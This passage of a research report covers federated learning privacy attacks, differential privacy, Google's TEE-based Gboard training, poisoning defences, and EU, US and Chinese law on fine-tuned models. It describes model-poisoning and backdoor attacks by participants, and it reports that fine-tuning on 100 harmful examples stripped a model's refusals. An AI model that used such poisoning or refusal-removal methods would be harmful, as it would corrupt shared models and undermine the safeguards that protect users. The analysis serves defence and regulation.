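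The four attacks depend on different assumptions, and clipping and noise affect them differently. Clipping limits the size of each update, just as DP-SGD limits the size of gradients.

| Attack | Who carries it out | Does secure aggregation stop it? | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meerza and colleagues | An operator who follows the rules | Yes, it needs one device's gradients | Clipping with very little noise cut the score from 77 to 59 |
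| Sami and colleagues | An operator who alters the model | No | Clipping stopped it; the noise tested did not |
| Shi and colleagues | An operator who alters the adapter | No | The main tests used neither |
| Shrikanth and colleagues | Another participant | No, it uses the total | Every tested level of noise stopped it; clipping did not |

### User-level differential privacy

Differential privacy combines clipping and noise, neither of which is reliable alone. The tampered models in the MineGrad study probably produced gradients so large that fixed noise made little difference until clipping shrank them.

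Meerza and colleagues label one of their tests differential privacy, but they added too little noise for it to show that the method fails. Their noise was about a thirty-thousandth of the clipping limit, while one of Google's older Gboard runs used noise more than seven times its clipping limit. The ε that Meerza and colleagues report is the clipping limit itself, not a privacy guarantee.

User-level differential privacy covers everything one person contributes, instead of single records. The training program clips each device's whole update to a length C, adds noise to the total and restricts how often each device can take part:

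new weights = old weights + (Σ clip(Δᵢ, C) + noise) / n

The noise needed to hide one person's update doesn't grow with the number of devices, so it affects the average less in a large group. The same noise has 650 times as much effect on an average over 10 hospitals as on one over 6,500 phones. Small groups therefore lose much more accuracy, and they are also the most exposed to the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues.

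If the operator adds the noise, participants have to trust it to do so. *DP-FedLoRA* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) instead has each device clip its LoRA matrices and add noise before sending them. This protects the device even from the operator, but the total noise grows in proportion to the square root of the number of devices. With 6,500 phones, the total would be about 81 times as noisy as if the operator had added the same amount once. Secure aggregation allows a compromise in which each phone adds a small share of the noise and only the total has enough.

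Training across a large group of phones can provide strong privacy guarantees. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that by February 2024, Google's Gboard keyboard had more than 30 next-word models with user-level differential privacy guarantees, in over 15 countries. Their ε ranged from 0.994 to 13.69, with δ at 10⁻¹⁰. Google considers an ε of 1 strong and 10 reasonable. Brazil's Portuguese model reached 0.994 by using more than 12,000 phones per round and letting each take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. Spain has fewer users, and its model's ε improved from 8.9 to 3.42.

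Only two of those models, for English in the US and Spanish in Spain, also used secure aggregation. For the others, users had to trust Google not to inspect individual updates. By July 2025 Google had extended differential privacy to every production Gboard language model trained on user data, as Xu and Zhang report in *Synthetic and federated* (2025), but the system still relied on a trusted server.

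### Google's 2026 system

In September 2026 Google described a replacement in which phones no longer calculate updates. They upload encrypted training data, and Google's servers do the training inside trusted execution environments:

1. The phone checks a public log for two things: the software of the service that manages the encryption keys, and the programs that may use its data.
2. It encrypts the selected training data, ties it to the list of permitted programs and uploads it.
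3. A server starts one of those programs inside protected hardware. The key service, which also runs in protected hardware, provides the decryption key only if the hardware proves that the right program is running.
4. The program trains the model with differential privacy and releases only the results.

Outsiders can read the published programs and check how they add noise. In the old system, a determined expert could inspect the software on the phone but could not see what the server did.

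Daly and colleagues compared the two systems on Japanese and English models:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Phones that contributed, Japanese model | 8.5 million in 38 days | 17.8 million in about 6 days |
| Most rounds any phone took part in, English model | 8 | 3 |
| Noise needed for the same privacy, English model | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| Privacy budget in the live test, English model | 0.641 | 0.215 |
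| Training time, English model | 2 months | 3 weeks |

The old system reached fewer phones because each had to be charging, on Wi-Fi and free when the server needed it. Of 35.5 million phones available at some point, 20.5 million never received a task, and another 6.5 million received at least one but never finished any. In the new system, a phone has to upload its data only once. The program then has all the data before training starts and can spread each phone's contributions evenly across the rounds, which reduces the noise needed.

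In the live test, with 3.5 million phones in each group, people typed as fast with the new, more private model as with the old one and corrected its suggestions about as often. The paper's summary also mentions better accuracy, but this test did not show an improvement.

The privacy budget in the table is ρ, a measure related to ε. A standard conversion is

ε ≤ ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

With δ at 10⁻¹⁰, this gives an ε of about 8.3 for the old model and 4.7 for the new one, so cutting ρ to a third reduces ε by a little under half. For this kind of noise, ρ limits membership tests more tightly than ε does, since an ε of 4.7 alone would allow an almost perfect test. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, a test could identify at most about 5 per cent of the people whose data trained the new model, and 12 per cent for the old one.

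So far, the system has trained only models with up to 10 million weights, about a three-hundredth the size of the model Geyko and colleagues trained on an iPhone. Daly and colleagues say much larger models may need protected GPUs and faster connections between machines. The decryption keys are meant to expire, for instance after 30 days, but the system enforces this only on a best-effort basis. Google can also see which uploads each round uses, but not what they contain.

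Privacy here depends entirely on the protected hardware, which Daly and colleagues acknowledge has known weaknesses. For example, an observer can sometimes infer secrets from a program's timing or memory use. The TEE.fail attack requires physical access, which Google has to its own servers.

### Does the data still stay on the phone?

The system isn't federated learning in the ordinary sense, because a copy of the raw training data leaves the phone. Google still calls it federated learning, under a definition it proposed in 2024. That definition requires that participants control their data, which programs may use it and how those programs anonymise the results, but it doesn't require training to happen on the device.

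The argument for the new definition is that keeping raw data on users' devices was never enough to protect their privacy. Updates can reveal the text used to compute them, and users of the old system couldn't check what the server did with those updates. The new system releases the key to the uploads only to listed programs, so an employee couldn't use an unlisted program to train a different model on them.

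The drawback is that a failure could now expose much more. Someone who defeated the hardware's protections could directly read the uploaded text of millions of people at once, without reconstructing it from gradients. Under the old system, they would have found only updates, many of them already combined.

The new system probably protects users better against curious staff and undisclosed uses of their data, but less well against a complete hardware failure. The claim "Your data never leaves your phone" would be false, but a company could accurately say that the data leaves the phone encrypted and that only published programs can use it, provided the hardware works.

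### Poisoned contributions

Participants can attack the shared model as well as each other's privacy. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes data poisoning, in which a participant alters its training examples, from model poisoning, in which it writes a false update directly. The attacker may want to plant a backdoor or just make the model worse. Model poisoning is the stronger attack because the update doesn't have to resemble one that real training would produce.

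*GuardFed* (2025) cites a proof that plain averaging cannot withstand even one such participant. If nine devices send +1 and the tenth sends −59, the average is −5. Clipping, which limits the size of each update, also helps here. With a limit of 1, the tenth device can lower the average only from 1 to 0.8. Someone who controls many devices can still do more damage.

Operators can look for updates that differ sharply from the rest, or compare each one with an update computed from trusted data. Both checks require individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. An operator who sees only the total of 12 in the earlier example can't tell whether the phones sent 4, 7 and 1 or 40, −29 and 1. Even when operators can see every update, these checks can miss attacks. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes attacks that keep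 false updates within the normal range of honest ones but still damage the model.

*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) avoids the conflict by evaluating only the combined model. Participants test it on their own data and report the loss. The operator uses these reports to adjust the reputations of the previous round's participants, then chooses those with the best reputations for the next round. This works with secure aggregation, but dishonest participants could report false losses, and tests on ordinary data would probably miss a backdoor.

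The operator can also cheat. *PRoVeFL* (2026) lists deliberately incorrect averaging among the main threats, and *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) points out that secure aggregation doesn't stop an operator from altering the finished model. Stronger protocols let participants verify the calculation, but they still add a lot of overhead for models with billions of weights.

Google's new design should make model poisoning harder, because phones upload examples and the published program calculates the updates. A dishonest participant could still upload false text. The program could check each contribution for signs of poisoning without showing it to Google. The published results cover privacy and typing, so they don't show how well such a check would work.

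## Who is legally responsible for a fine-tuned model?

In the European Union, someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model takes on its developer's legal duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the computing used for the original training, which almost never happens. Other duties don't depend on the amount of computing. Using a tuned model to rank job applicants can bring heavy obligations however small the training run was, and data protection law applies even if only one customer record is used.

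### The one-third test

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on providers, meaning those who develop a model or system and place it on the market under their own name. It mentions fine-tuning but doesn't specify when a person who modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill that gap. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters its generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk that the Act associates with the most advanced models). The indicative sign of such a change is

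computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original

A modifier who can't be expected to know the original figure, and can't estimate it, uses a fixed number of operations:

| Original model | Fallback threshold |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Any other general-purpose model | A third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² |

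The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but none of the 11 changes recorded in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, affects this test. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

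It isn't always clear who has modified a model. In a footnote on fine-tuning through a hosted service, the European Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. If so, the modifier is probably OpenAI when a customer fine-tunes GPT-4.1, and the company itself when it trains a model on its own machines. Tinker is harder to classify because the customer can gain control of the weights.

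A modifier who passes the threshold has to document only the modification, including the new training data. The modifier must also have a copyright policy, publish a summary of that data and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

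### A phone and a company project

When the original and modified models are the same size, the test depends only on the number of training tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the modifier has to train on a third as many tokens as the original developer did to reach the threshold. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3-3B, the model in the iPhone experiment, on about 11.2 trillion tokens. A third of that is 3.7 trillion, while the phone trained on 0.64 million tokens in one run. At one such run per night, it would need about 16,000 years to reach the threshold. Even then, its owner wouldn't be a provider without placing the model on the market.

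Thomson Reuters's legal model is a closer call, though the numbers here are rough. Its final training run cost less than $450,000. If a GPU costs $3 an hour and sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, that sum buys about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. Alibaba trained its previous generation of models, Qwen3, on about 36 trillion tokens. If Qwen3.5-397B saw as many and uses 17 billion of its weights for each token, its training took

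6 × 17 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations

| | Phone run | Thomson's final run |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | About 1.6 × 10²³ |
| A third of the original training | 6.7 × 10²² | About 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Share of the threshold | 0.00002% | 13% |

On these assumptions, Thomson Reuters's project, one of the more ambitious by a company in 2026, falls well short of the main test's threshold. But its computing would be almost five times the fallback figure of 3.3 × 10²². Whether Thomson Reuters owes a provider's duties therefore depends on whether it can estimate how much computing Alibaba used. The Commission's guidelines explain how to make such estimates, so the main test probably applies.

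A model used only inside an organisation can still fall under EU rules. The European Commission counts internal use as placing the model on the market if that use is essential to a service for other people or affects people's rights. A hospital that writes discharge letters with its own model would probably meet at least one of these conditions. An employer that only buys its staff licences for a model already on the EU market has no provider's duties for that model.

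### Why the Commission counts computing

The Commission expects a modification this large to change a model enough that regulators and other companies need new documentation. The modification would also probably use a lot of new data, which makes the copyright duties relevant. For the most advanced models, the Commission also says the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a modification would change the systemic risk. A relative threshold also treats small and large models alike, because training a larger model on the same data takes more computing.

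The amount of computing used is also a practical measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, whereas it can measure a change in behaviour only afterwards, with the right tests. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, in a study for the Commission's research centre, describe how hard it is to set a threshold based on behaviour, and recommend experiments to check whether measures such as computing predict changes in behaviour. The Commission accepts that few modifications pass its computing threshold today and may revise its approach.

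### What the test misses

Experiments on safety training show that the amount of computing used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes. Training on 100 harmful examples was enough to remove nearly all of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals. On a model of that size, five passes through 100 examples of 500 tokens each would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, which is the same as the phone run and nearly three million times less than the lowest threshold.

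*The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, gives the example of an organisation that fine-tunes one of the most advanced models on hate speech. If the organisation isn't a provider, nobody has to evaluate the new model. The organisation has no duty to assess the risk, the original developer didn't do the fine-tuning and may not know about it, and a chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system under the Act.

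The AI Office had consulted on a second trigger, which would also have made the modifier a provider if the added computing pushed the model's total past 10²⁵ operations. Adding 2 × 10²⁴ operations to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ would have met this trigger. The final rules for modifiers omit it, and the same modification is well below their threshold of one third of the original computing. Hacker and Holweg supported the second trigger because it would have stopped companies from splitting a large training project between them to avoid the stricter duties.

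Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding a short risk review, called a consequence scan, for every modification. If the scan finds a major new risk, the modifier becomes a provider, however much computing power the modification used. Under this test, tuning on well-curated industrial data usually wouldn't make the modifier a provider, while tuning on hate speech would. The proposal isn't law, and it would give small companies less certainty than a numerical threshold alone. A scan based mainly on the training data would also miss cases in which ordinary examples weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. Running the same safety tests on the base and tuned models would catch more of these cases, and they recommend such tests too.

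Companies below the threshold can still be liable for damage. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats a business as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. Keeping a copy of the base model helps because giving both versions the same request can show whether fine-tuning caused the fault.

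### When a new use brings new duties

Under Article 25 of the Act, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system without training anything, if it gives a system that wasn't high-risk a high-risk purpose such as recruitment or credit scoring. Hacker and Holweg give the example of an HR department that uses ChatGPT for a first screening of a few candidates. In their reading, the company becomes a provider at once, even if a person checks every result.

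The support company would face the same rule if it began ranking job applicants with the model it had tuned on customer messages. It would need a risk management system, suitable data, logs and human oversight, and would have to complete a conformity assessment before using the system. Parliament and member states have already adopted these duties, but the 2026 amendments postponed them until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as employment, and until 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products.

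Whether a tool is high-risk depends on its use. Under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk if its scores are the main input to the decision, while one that looks for discriminatory wording in job adverts is not. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes that if a seller presents a tuned model as suitable for almost anything and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended under the draft. A company selling a support model should therefore state in its instructions and advertising that customers may not use it to assess job applicants.

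The Act now directly addresses the removal of safeguards in one area. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers anyone who uses a system for this purpose, including by getting round its safeguards, regardless of the amount of computing involved. Developers must take reasonable measures against foreseeable misuse, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) requires them to anticipate only circumvention "without significant technical modification". It doesn't specify whether fine-tuning counts as a significant modification. If it does, the developer of an open-weight image model wouldn't have had to prevent misuse through fine-tuning in advance, but might have to respond after learning of it.

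### Who answers for the personal data

The GDPR gives most duties to the controller, who decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data for the controller, under a contract and according to the controller's instructions.

| Setting | Controller | Processor |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning | The customer | The operator |
| In-house fine-tuning | The organisation | The cloud company, if the machines are rented |
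| On-device personalisation | Often nobody, if the use is purely personal; possibly the app's maker | A cloud company that stores backups for the controller, if there is one |
| Federated learning | The company that organises the training, perhaps jointly with other participants | Contractors that run the servers |

The contract alone doesn't settle these roles. An operator that uses a customer's data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. Thinking Machines Lab's right to anonymise personal data "for its own purposes" could make it a controller, because anonymising data is a form of processing. A hospital using a hosted service remains responsible for choosing a suitable processor and for having a legal basis to train on its patients' letters.

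The household exemption covers what a person does with data in a purely personal or household activity. Training an adapter on one's own messages would normally qualify, even though the messages include a friend's words. But the Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly. It held that the exemption didn't cover a woman who described her colleagues on a public web page (*Lindqvist*, 2003) or a home security camera that also filmed the street (*Ryneš*, 2014). Someone who published a personal adapter, or used it to answer clients, would probably lose the exemption too.

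The exemption protects the owner of the phone but not companies that provide the means of processing. An app's maker could be a controller if it decides which messages the phone trains on and for what purpose. The Court held in *Jehovah's Witnesses* (2018) that an organisation can be a joint controller without having access to the data, so the maker could be responsible even if the messages never leave the phone. If the maker only sells a general tool and the owner chooses the messages and the purpose, the case for treating the maker as a controller is much weaker.

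### When the model itself is personal data

If a tuned model counts as personal data, the GDPR's rules apply to the weights as well as to the training file. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely, taking into account all the means that someone might reasonably use:

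- extracting personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model
- obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident

The Board expects developers to support a claim of anonymity with evidence, including tests against extraction and membership inference. Whether a customer-support adapter qualifies as anonymous may depend on how well the company removed duplicates from the training data, since repeated secrets are much easier to extract. Training with differential privacy would strengthen the claim. A model built to supply personal data can't be anonymous, and the Board's examples include one fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice. An adapter that answers questions about its owner seems to fall into this category too.

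Hamburg's data protection commissioner took a different view in July 2024, arguing that a language model doesn't store personal data because its weights hold only statistical relationships between pieces of words. On that view, people can demand changes to a model's answers but not to its weights. The Board later rejected any general rule of this kind in its opinion and said each model must be assessed separately.

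In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether each can reasonably identify the people. The case concerned comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, not an AI model, but by analogy an adapter might be personal data for the hospital that still has the letters and not for a stranger who can't link its output to anyone. The hospital couldn't escape its own duties by arguing that the stranger can't identify the patients.

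Courts in copyright cases have also disagreed about what weights contain. In November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models held copies of song lyrics that simple prompts could extract, while the High Court in London found that the image model Stable Diffusion didn't store copies of Getty's photographs. Neither court ruled on data protection, but both relied partly on evidence about memorisation, as the Board's test does.

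Some of this problem also affects a company that downloads a base model. If the model contains personal data that its developer processed unlawfully, the Board expects the company to have made a suitable check before using it, for example by looking into where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found a breach.

### What erasure requires

People can ask a controller to erase their data, for example after withdrawing consent or when the controller no longer needs it. The right has exceptions, such as records that the law requires a hospital to keep. The controller has to act without undue delay and normally report back within a month, though it can extend this deadline by two months for complex cases. A company that groups erasure requests together so it can retrain its model less often therefore can't wait very long.

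An erasure request applies to the record in the training file and its copies, and also to the model's weights unless the tuned model is anonymous. The GDPR doesn't prescribe a technical method, but a filter that hides a phone number while leaving it recoverable is hard to describe as erasure. The support company can retrain its adapter for a few dollars, so it would struggle to argue that retraining is an unreasonable effort. Under the Board's opinion, authorities can order a developer that trained on data unlawfully to delete the dataset or even the model, if a milder measure won't work.

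### The United States and China

The United States has no general federal law on who is responsible for a fine-tuned model, but regulators have used older laws against companies that trained models on improperly obtained data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. State law goes further, and three California statutes treat fine-tuning in different ways.

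California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning counts towards that total, but the law covers a developer only if its own computing exceeds the threshold or it intends to use that much. Thomson's final run would use about 1/600 of that amount. The state's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on the same day and has no computing threshold. Anyone who offers the public a generative AI system must publish a summary of the training data, and must do so again when fine-tuning materially changes what the system does or how well it does it. A $3.30 fine-tuning job could therefore bring the support company's chatbot under AB 2013 if people in California can use it. The law would not apply to a model that only a hospital's medical staff use.

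California's privacy statute also answers a question that European authorities have disputed, which is whether a model can itself count as personal data. Since 2025, the statute's definition of personal information has included AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". The law applies mainly to larger businesses and to companies that trade in personal data, so it may not cover a small firm whose adapter leaks such data.

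China regulates the fine-tuning data directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to both pre-training and "optimisation training", the official term for fine-tuning. Providers must use data and base models from lawful sources, and need consent or another legal ground to use personal information. A voluntary national standard, GB/T 45652-2025, adds detailed security requirements for the data used in both stages. The Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to a company that tunes a model only for its own staff, although the company must still follow China's separate data protection law.
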